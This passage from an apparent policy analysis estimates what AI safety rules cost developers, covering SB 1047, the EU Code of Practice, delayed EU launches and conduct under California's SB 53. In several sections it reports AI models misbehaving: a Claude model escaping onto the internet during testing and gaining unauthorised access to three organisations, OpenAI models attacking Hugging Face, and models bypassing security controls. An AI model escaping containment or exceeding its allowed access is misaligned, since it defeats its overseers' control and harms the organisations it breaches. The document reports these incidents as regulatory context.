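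In the message, Newsom discussed innovation only in general terms, warning against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement" and against "unnecessarily thwarting" AI's promise. He did not predict that companies would leave, and he noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. A law that followed his reasoning could have cost the industry more than SB 1047, because regulating small models in dangerous uses would have applied the rules to companies with much smaller budgets.

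The forecasts predicted what would happen if SB 1047 became law, so the veto made it impossible to test them directly. A developer's decision to stay in California or publish its weights under a different law does not prove it would have done the same under SB 1047.

One premise was that the bill's thresholds would soon cover a large number of start-ups, which Andreessen Horowitz called "a virtual certainty". By April 2025, about eight months after the firm's letter, Kumar and Manning counted only two models above 10^26 FLOP worldwide.

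## Industry claims and conduct under the EU rules for general-purpose AI

Before the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, companies made predictions about them similar to those about SB 1047, which never took effect. Mistral, a French developer that had asked for a two-year delay, signed the Code of Practice. Meta refused to sign and warned that the rules would hold back frontier AI in Europe, but it has kept launching AI products there.

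### Requests for a pause

In July 2025, 44 large European businesses asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock" on the AI Act. The signatories included Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP, according to TipRanks. These companies mostly use AI or build it into other products, so the Act's rules for high-risk systems affect them more than the duties on frontier developers do. Their letter is therefore weak evidence that the rules for AI models deter anyone from training one. Mistral and other European AI companies also asked for a two-year delay, which the Commission rejected, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Mistral's request is stronger evidence because the company trains its own models.

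IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the Computer & Communications Industry Association's complaint that the Code was too prescriptive and would burden the companies that signed it. The Information Technology Industry Council asked for guidelines that left enough time to comply. Neither trade association's statement includes a cost estimate, but the request for more time was fair, because the Commission had planned to publish the Code in May and released it on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began.

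The computer industry's association objected more to the copyright chapter than to the safety chapter, whose measures it said had been streamlined. Several members of the European Parliament instead accused the Commission of allowing late changes that weakened risk assessment and public transparency.

Companies later got part of the pause they wanted. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) summarises the amendment and mentions new bans on sexual deepfakes, but no change to the duties for general-purpose models. The amendment therefore gave manufacturers such as Bosch at least another year to comply, but did not help frontier developers.

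### Who signed and who refused

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. Kaplan wrote that the Code created "legal uncertainties" for developers (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Kaplan also objected that some of its measures went far beyond the Act, and predicted that this overreach would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe" (City AM, *Meta*). As in the SB 1047 debate, the objection was mainly to unclear legal obligations, and Kaplan did not estimate what compliance would cost.

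Other large developers were more willing to sign the Code. OpenAI called it a workable way to meet the rules. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would probably sign, in remarks reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Google signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, wrote that the Act and the Code could still slow AI in Europe, mainly through departures from EU copyright law, slow approvals and the exposure of trade secrets.

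The table is based on the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| Company | Transparency and copyright chapters | Safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Not signed | Signed |
| Meta | Not signed | Not signed |
| Aleph Alpha, Cohere, IBM and 12 others | Signed | Optional for a company with no systemic-risk model |

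xAI accepted only the safety chapter, which contains the most expensive duties, and described the copyright provisions as overreach. If the cost of safety work had been its main concern, it would have had more reason to refuse the safety chapter and sign the other two.

The number of signatures is weak evidence of what the safety duties cost, because most signatories are small companies that the safety chapter doesn't affect. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) reports that the chapter's authors expected it to cover 5 to 15 providers at a time. The behaviour of the companies in the first three rows is better evidence.

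The Commission announced 26 signatories on 1 August 2025 (Kroet, 2025), but the later list has 21 plus xAI. Signatories can withdraw at any time, but Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI have all stayed. That suggests they find the Code tolerable, or at least better than leaving it, since they would still have to comply with the Act. No leading Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, is on the list.

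### What signing saves

The Commission told developers in July 2025 that signing the code of practice would bring "a reduced administrative burden and increased legal certainty" (European Commission) compared with proving compliance in some other way. This claim does not address whether complying with the law costs little overall.

A company that does not sign the Code has to report its safety measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a "gap analysis" comparing the company's measures with the Code's. Meta, which rejected the Code, therefore still has good reason to study it closely. The Commission also warns that non-signers may face more requests for information and access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

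The AI Office said it would not necessarily treat signatories as breaking the Code if they had not carried out every commitment immediately after signing, and gave cybersecurity as an example of work that takes time. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code.

The saving is probably real but small. Suppose a gap analysis took eight lawyers and engineers two months. At $600,000 a year each, including overheads, they would cost $800,000. That is 0.006% of the $14 billion Meta paid for a stake in the data company Scale AI, largely to recruit its founder. Meta can easily afford to stay outside the Code, so its refusal to sign doesn't show that the duties are expensive. The extra paperwork would matter more to a start-up.

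Legal certainty could be worth more than the saving in staff time, but the Code offers only limited certainty. Samwald and colleagues state in its opening pages that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A signatory could spend heavily on the listed measures and still face a dispute over whether they were good enough. Kaplan's complaint about uncertainty therefore has some basis, although refusing to sign leaves Meta with even less guidance.

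### A code without a price

Signatories to the Code recognise that assessing and reducing systemic risks "merit significant investment of time and resources", but the Code does not specify an amount. Under the Code, developers can reduce this investment by sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, and they need not repeat an assessment that still fits the model.

Analysts disagree about how much of this investment the Code adds. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the safety chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". Soder and Prović think the chapter mirrors the safety policies that OpenAI and Anthropic already had, while adding detail such as risk thresholds that a company must set in advance. Both can be right, because a company may already have a framework and run the right kinds of test but still have to do this work more often and to a higher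 standard. For example, the Code requires a company to review its framework at least every 12 months and to estimate when its models will reach a higher tier of risk. These tasks mostly take staff time. Keeping tests and defences at the "state of the art" could cost far more, but nobody can estimate that cost until the AI Office makes clear what it will accept.

The same problem arises with the staff and computing that the Code requires for safety. A company must give the people who manage its risks "appropriate" resources, including money and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides their work into four functions: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who own it, and checking that the system works. Five people per function at $600,000 each would cost $12 million a year, or 0.06% of Anthropic's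 research and development budget. But the Code does not specify how many people are enough, and a large company already employs some of them.

In ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*, Dirk Schrader of the security company Netwrix similarly expected the real security burden to depend on technical specifications that did not yet exist, which would define an "appropriate level of cybersecurity". Neither the Commission nor the main industry associations seems to have published a cost estimate for the general-purpose duties as adopted, so The Future Society's 2023 figures remain the nearest substitute.

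Companies' publications don't fill the gap in cost information. OpenAI has published its Frontier Governance Framework, but not a budget for carrying it out. The regulator sees much more than the public does, because signatories send their full frameworks to the AI Office within five business days of confirming them. Developers have been less forthcoming about training data. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many companies have provided only a thin version of the public summary the Act requires, or none at all. They are more likely to fear helping competitors, or copyright holders who might sue them, than to be deterred by the expense, because the Commission supplies a template and the companies know what they trained on.

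### Late and withheld launches

Companies and critics often point to products that reach Europe late as evidence that the EU's AI rules are driving innovation away. The best-known cases had other causes:

| Product | What happened in the EU | Stated reason | Area of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI withdrew it from Italy for four weeks in spring 2023 | An order from Italy's privacy regulator | Data protection |
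| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, almost four months after the US and UK | Ireland's privacy regulator wanted more information | Data protection |
| Meta AI assistant | Arrived in March 2025, 18 months after the US | Ireland's privacy regulator objected to training on users' posts | Data protection |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | Meta withheld them in 2024 | An "unpredictable" regulatory environment | Mainly data protection |
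| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, five months after the US | Duties to open Apple's devices to competitors | Competition |
| Meta's Muse agent | Arrived on 7 December 2026, three months after the US | None known | Unclear |

The first five delays began before August 2025, when developers' first duties under the model rules took effect. A company could still have held back a product because it expected those duties. Meta's explanation for withholding Llama was vague enough to include them, but Axios reported at the time that Meta's problem was how to train on Europeans' data under the EU's privacy law. That makes Meta's decision, which Lofgren cited as a warning to California, a poor precedent for a bill about catastrophic risk.

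In the clearest case, Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, in June 2024 for keeping its new AI features off iPhones in the EU. It released the same features on Macs there that October, five months before they came to iPhones. The competition law's duties covered Apple's phone and tablet software but not its Mac software, whereas a rule about AI models would have affected both.

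Muse, an agent that can book trips or buy gifts for its users, is the only product in the table that launched after the model rules took effect. It runs on a model called Muse Spark. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September, in the United Kingdom about eleven weeks later and in the EU two weeks after that (Faisal 2026, *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU*). The AI Act does not apply in the UK, so something else probably delayed the UK launch. If the same cause also delayed the EU launch, the Act could explain at most the last two weeks of the 90-day delay there.

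Even those two weeks may have had nothing to do with the Act. *Meta launches Muse in the EU* (Hutchinson, 2026) links the launch to concerns about privacy and the agent's access to personal data. Meta also had to prepare for local markets, and connecting the agent to local shops and travel companies takes time. *Meet Muse* (Meta, 2026) advertises the agent with a ski weekend in the French Alps and handmade gifts from Berlin's Christmas markets.

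Attributing every late launch to the model rules would therefore overstate the delay they cause, and repealing them would leave the privacy and competition laws in place. Comparing launch dates can also understate the delay. If a developer spends three extra weeks on tests that the Act requires and then releases the model everywhere on the same day, the release is three weeks later in both Europe and America, and the comparison shows no gap.

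### Meta's models outside the Code

Meta's own conduct has so far fit poorly with Kaplan's prediction. In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude at coding and professional work. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, notes that Meta published no benchmarks to support this claim and had initially offered the model only to developers. Meta plans to use the model in the paid version of the Muse agent, which is now on sale in the EU.

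Constantin also suggests that Meta's duties depend on whether it publishes Muse Wonder's weights. But the Act's exemption for open models doesn't cover those with systemic risk, as Constantin (2026) had explained a month earlier in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and a model that really matches Claude almost certainly used more than that, so Meta would save little by publishing the weights.

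Meta's conduct shows that a company can reject the Code, call the rules harmful and still find the European market worth the cost of complying with the Act. Meta might have launched more in Europe, or sooner, without the rules, but its conduct is not enough to tell.

### The first requests for information

Until August 2026, a developer that ignored the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models risked little. Since then, the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models and order changes, and the Commission has been able to impose fines. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that the EU's first move was to write to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia in the last week of August.

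Euractiv's account suggests that most of these requests concerned copyright. The Commission asked over 30 companies about copyright, but asked only certain developers of the most advanced models about safety. It asked these developers how they stopped people or AI systems from stealing a model, what access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored a model's use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said some developers received no request because they had already been in close contact with the Commission. A company that fails to answer gets a second request, and can be fined if it ignores that one too.

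Answering costs little compared with frontier development budgets. If a reply took 830 hours, ten times what BIS allowed for one of its proposed quarterly reports, it would cost about $83,500 at the lawyers' wage used earlier, or $830,000 with outside lawyers at $1,000 an hour. The higher figure is 0.004% of Anthropic's yearly research and development spending. Changes the Commission asks a company to make afterwards could cost far more.

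The AI Office is small for this work. Before its new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. The Commission plans a European centre for evaluating models, but does not expect it to operate until 2027 (European Commission). For now, the Office has to rely heavily on companies' documents and outside evaluators. This may keep the cost of enforcement to companies low for a while, especially for those whose models cause no public incident.

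### OpenAI, Anthropic and the research exemption

Soon after OpenAI's Hugging Face attack became known, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

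The Commission may next open formal investigations. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it was preparing to open them that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Both companies drew the Commission's attention even though they had signed the whole Code. This doesn't disprove the claim that signatories have an easier time, because almost any regulator would ask questions after such incidents. A better test would compare how often the AI Office contacts Meta with how often it contacts a signatory that has had no serious incident. Outsiders can't yet make that comparison because the Commission has not named the companies that received its August requests.

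The legal dispute is about when the Act begins to apply. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no authority over them. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research.

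The Code supports the Commission's side. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted that developers should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including its development before release. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* also describes testing before release as "key to reducing risk". It would be odd if the Act required a developer to test a model for dangerous hacking skills but did not cover the model's escape during the test.

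The lawyers' argument is still serious, because a voluntary code cannot widen the law it helps companies follow. The Act can require a developer to evaluate a model by the day it goes on the market without regulating how the developer runs each experiment. The answer may also depend on which models escaped, since the exemption covers models only before they are on the market.

Much of the cost of the EU rules could depend on whether the Act covers tests before release. If it does, every developer of a systemic-risk model in Europe has a legal duty to secure its test environments, which OpenAI's rebuilding after the Hugging Face attack suggests would be expensive. If it doesn't, a developer could keep weaker defences around its experiments without breaking EU law, as long as it met its duties by the time the model reached the market.

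## What developers did after US state laws took effect

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, while the New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027. Nearly all the evidence on how developers behave under US frontier safety laws therefore comes from eleven months in one state. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published compliance frameworks. OpenAI, which once opposed the law, has asked for a stricter one, and spending on computing has kept rising. California does not seem to have fined anyone under the law.

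### Two safety policies per company

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect. It explains how the company assesses and limits the risk that its models could sabotage work, escape control, or help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covers how the company protects model weights and responds to safety incidents.

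Much of what Anthropic does to comply predates the laws. It has had a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023 and was already publishing a system card with each new model. Anthropic describes much of its compliance framework as "an evolution of practices we've followed for years", but doesn't estimate how much was new. The clearest additions are the legal duty to follow the framework and the work of maintaining it alongside the older policy, which Anthropic keeps for commitments that go beyond the law or differ from it. If three people on $600,000 a year each worked on the framework full time, they would cost $1.8 million a year, or 0.009% of Anthropic's yearly research and development spending.

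Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls SB 53 an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the public can monitor and the state can enforce. Anthropic sees the same benefit, since companies can no longer quietly drop those commitments when competition intensifies.

OpenAI also has two policies, and the differences between them have led to a complaint. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, commits the company to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI then broke SB 53 at least three times. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6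 Astra assign no tiers. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older Preparedness Framework, which according to the Midas Project doesn't cover loss of control. OpenAI says it is confident it complies with the law.

Cost probably doesn't explain the missing tiers. Assigning a tier to each of three releases in four categories would cost about $240,000, at 200 hours per assignment and the lawyers' wage of $100.61 an hour. New tests for loss of control would cost more, but OpenAI was already spending heavily on containing its models. The maximum fine for three violations is $3 million, or 0.006% of OpenAI's 2026 computing budget, so it gives the company little reason to hurry.

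### A hack below the reporting threshold

California does not seem to have published a count of the incident reports it has received. The state said that the best-known incident of the year, OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, did not meet SB 53's threshold, so OpenAI did not have to report it (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, told Pho that Newsom should have gone with the original draft.

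The EU's reporting rules are broader than SB 53's. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the attack under the Act, though similar incidents in future may fall outside it. SB 53's reporting duty has cost little, partly because it defines reportable incidents narrowly.

By 30 September, OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its models, such as bypassing security controls or possibly disrupting an online service (Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). If a broader duty also required a 40-hour report to the state for each case, the reports would cost about $400,000 in total. Finding and investigating the cases costs far more, but OpenAI has to do that anyway to know whom to notify.

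Enforcement has come through investigations. California announced a subpoena to OpenAI and said it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law (California Department of Justice, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). The state sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

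Fighting a case like this can cost more than complying with SB 53. Twenty outside lawyers each working 2,000 hours a year at $1,000 an hour would cost $40 million a year, more than three times the earlier illustrative total of $11.3 million for testing, an audit and documentation. But the suit rests on older laws, so most of that expense could arise without SB 53.

### Gaps that the Carnegie review found

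The Carnegie Endowment's November review, *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and twelve co-authors, treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and publish the reasoning, and gives public bodies some power to check it.

According to the review, California should strengthen the system for evaluating models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Each step would add to developers' costs. Some of the current burden also depends on decisions the state has not yet made, such as which companies the policy should cover, how officials sort incident information, and how detailed a framework must be, since ten pages or two hundred could satisfy the same statutory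 wording.

The review's contributors know the subject well, but several now have a stake in it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, which supported the law, and Michael Chen has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, the agency that receives the companies' reports.

Another criticism is that some of the paperwork may be useless. Large developers must send the state a summary of their internal risk assessments every quarter, even when nothing has changed. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that this could become "bureaucratic sludge" unless the agency analyses the summaries and shares what it learns. If the summaries took as long to prepare as the federal reports proposed in 2024, they would cost about $33,500 a year. That is too little to deter anyone, but the money would be wasted if nobody used the summaries.

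John Bailey's October AEI assessment of the three state laws is more favourable. Bailey calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. A different author wrote the much more critical AEI analysis of New York's law that relied on chatbot estimates, so the difference does not show a change of mind.

### Overlap between states and federal equivalents

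Large developers will soon have to comply with three similar laws, and CSIS lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that also centre on published safety frameworks. The paperwork would be affordable even if developers had to redo all of it for each state. AEI's highest chatbot estimate for complying with New York's law was 2,810 hours in the first year. That much work would cost about $850,000 for three states and about $14 million for all fifty, or 0.07% of Anthropic's yearly research and development spending. Even if the estimate were five times too low, the fifty-state total would still be under 1% of that spending.

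Conflicting rules on timing would cost developers much more than filling in similar forms. Suppose two states each required a one-week review before release, and the reviews could not run at the same time. A day's delay to a major release could cost Anthropic over $30 million, so the second review alone could cost it more than $200 million. None of the three laws requires such a review, but the risk of these delays is a stronger argument for a single national standard than the paperwork is.

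All three laws already provide for developers to follow a federal standard in place of a state rule. Morrison Foerster explains that a state agency would first have to recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document as substantially equivalent to the state's rule or stricter than it. A developer could then file a declaration that it will follow the federal standard. Following that standard would satisfy the matching state duty, but breaking it would also break state law.

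The table shows which duties a federal standard could replace.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Replaceable | Replaceable | Replaceable |
| Safety framework | Still owed to the state | Still owed to the state | Replaceable |
| Yearly outside audit | No such duty | No such duty | Replaceable |
| Transparency report for each model | Still owed to the state | Still owed to the state | Unclear |
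| Other regular filings | Quarterly risk summaries | Quarterly risk summaries and a disclosure statement every two years | Quarterly risk summaries and a yearly disclosure statement |

The Illinois statute deals with frameworks and transparency reports in the same section, so a clause about framework duties might also cover the reports.

These clauses would save developers little in California and New York, where reportable incidents are rare. They could save more in Illinois, where a developer could avoid paying for two audits that each cost from $300,000 to several million dollars. The clauses also help the states by making courts less likely to find that a future federal law implicitly overrides the state laws.

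### One national standard, or state laws first

Anthropic wants Congress to require the largest developers nationwide to publish a safety framework and system cards, and to make it illegal for a company to lie about following its framework. An opinion article on Fox News argues that a patchwork of state rules cannot last. It proposes that the federal government regulate the most powerful systems, which affect national security, while states handle matters closer to people's lives.

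The case against waiting is that no binding federal standard exists. The lawmakers behind the state laws wrote in New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) that the summer's hacks "should serve as a warning shot to us all". The White House's process for reviewing frontier models, set up under an executive order of 2 June, is voluntary. In September, advocates of AI regulation complained in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the government had not published the framework for these reviews. A state could hardly accept a federal framework that developers and the public cannot read as equivalent to its own law.

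Waiting would also save developers little money. If Congress acts, companies can switch to the federal standard for the duties that the equivalence clauses cover, and they should be able to reuse much of the work behind a state framework. The bigger risk for developers is that states keep adding duties in the meantime. In November, the Governor of California endorsed recommendations for state-set standards for all AI companies, wider incident reporting, and state power to order an immediate shutdown or cap the use of AI to build its successors. Two bills introduced in December, AB 1 and SB 27, would put some of these ideas into law. If the standards applied to all AI companies, they would end the protection that SB 53 gives small developers.

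### OpenAI's change of position and the Joint Commitment

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack became public, it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted companies to be required to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

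By then, OpenAI was already building such safeguards, so a law requiring them would have added little to its costs but could have added a lot to those of a rival without them. The technology executive Darren Kimura told Quiroz-Gutierrez that competitors may be less able to absorb the expense. The request therefore shows that OpenAI can bear these duties, but it does not show that they are cheap. A rival that had to copy OpenAI's monitoring would pay far more for it than for any document SB 53 requires.

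At the end of September, OpenAI and other leading AI companies agreed with the White House on a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. This is apparently the agreement that Gan calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised more internal oversight and independent audits. The agreement is not legally binding, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the companies would have to make their promises more specific. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated the first version, although Meta had refused to sign the EU Code of Practice a year earlier. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the agreement as a step towards self-regulation but says it leaves questions open.

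If the companies keep these promises, a later legal duty to hire auditors will add less to their costs. A developer that already pays $1 million a year for a voluntary audit would pay nothing extra under Illinois's law if that audit satisfied the state, and would pay up to $1 million more if it needed a separate one. But the companies made these promises while under investigation and facing demands for stricter laws, so part of the cost of a voluntary audit should still be counted as a cost of regulation.

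A voluntary audit is also easier to cancel than a required one. California could enforce a company's promise to be audited only if the company wrote it into its SB 53 framework, so companies that want to remain free to cancel have a reason to leave it out.

### Location, releases and investment

Opponents of SB 1047 predicted in 2024 that companies would leave California or stop releasing models. Anthropic's share filing of October 2026 still lists its head office in San Francisco. This is weak evidence about relocation, because a company can keep its headquarters in place and hire new researchers elsewhere. Anthropic also supported SB 53 and is a public benefit corporation, legally required to weigh the public interest against profit, so it was not the company most likely to leave.

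OpenAI and Meta are better tests of whether SB 53 led developers to hold back releases. OpenAI had opposed the law but released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra while it was in force. Meta launched its Muse agent in the United States three months before launching it in the EU. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (Lidiard, Vereschak et al., 2026) notes that developers have sometimes released models late in Europe or not at all, so they do withhold products from whole markets when they see a reason to. SB 53 evidently didn't give OpenAI and Meta enough reason to hold back these releases in the United States.

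Investment grew quickly. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, 4.3 times as much as in the same months of 2025. OpenAI's computing budget roughly tripled, and the five largest cloud and technology companies planned to spend almost twice as much on data centres and equipment as they had the year before.

This growth rules out a collapse in investment, but it doesn't prove that the law had no effect. If SB 53 had reduced Anthropic's spending by 5%, the company would have spent $19.8 billion without the law, and its spending would have grown 4.5-fold instead of 4.3-fold. Nobody could detect that difference in the accounts, because demand for AI was rising so fast. Anthropic's revenue for those nine months was more than seven times its revenue for all of 2025.

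Comparing developers covered by SB 53 with those outside it would help isolate the law's effect, but it covers all the leading US developers. Chinese developers are a poor comparison because US export controls limit the chips they can buy. The best reason to doubt a 5% effect is that it would mean a law whose paperwork probably costs a few million dollars a year had discouraged about $1 billion of spending by one company in nine months. Fear of liability could in theory have that effect, but SB 53's fines are too small to be a likely cause.

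SB 53 also demands much less of developers than SB 1047, the bill critics attacked in 2024. It has no duty of reasonable care, and Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI Safety Act* notes that it also lacks the "kill switch" and outside audits of earlier proposals. How developers act under SB 53 is therefore some evidence of the burden of frameworks and reports, but very little evidence of how they would have reacted to SB 1047's liability rules. The November recommendations would bring back outside checks and shutdown powers, so a law based on them would be a closer test of the 2024 predictions.
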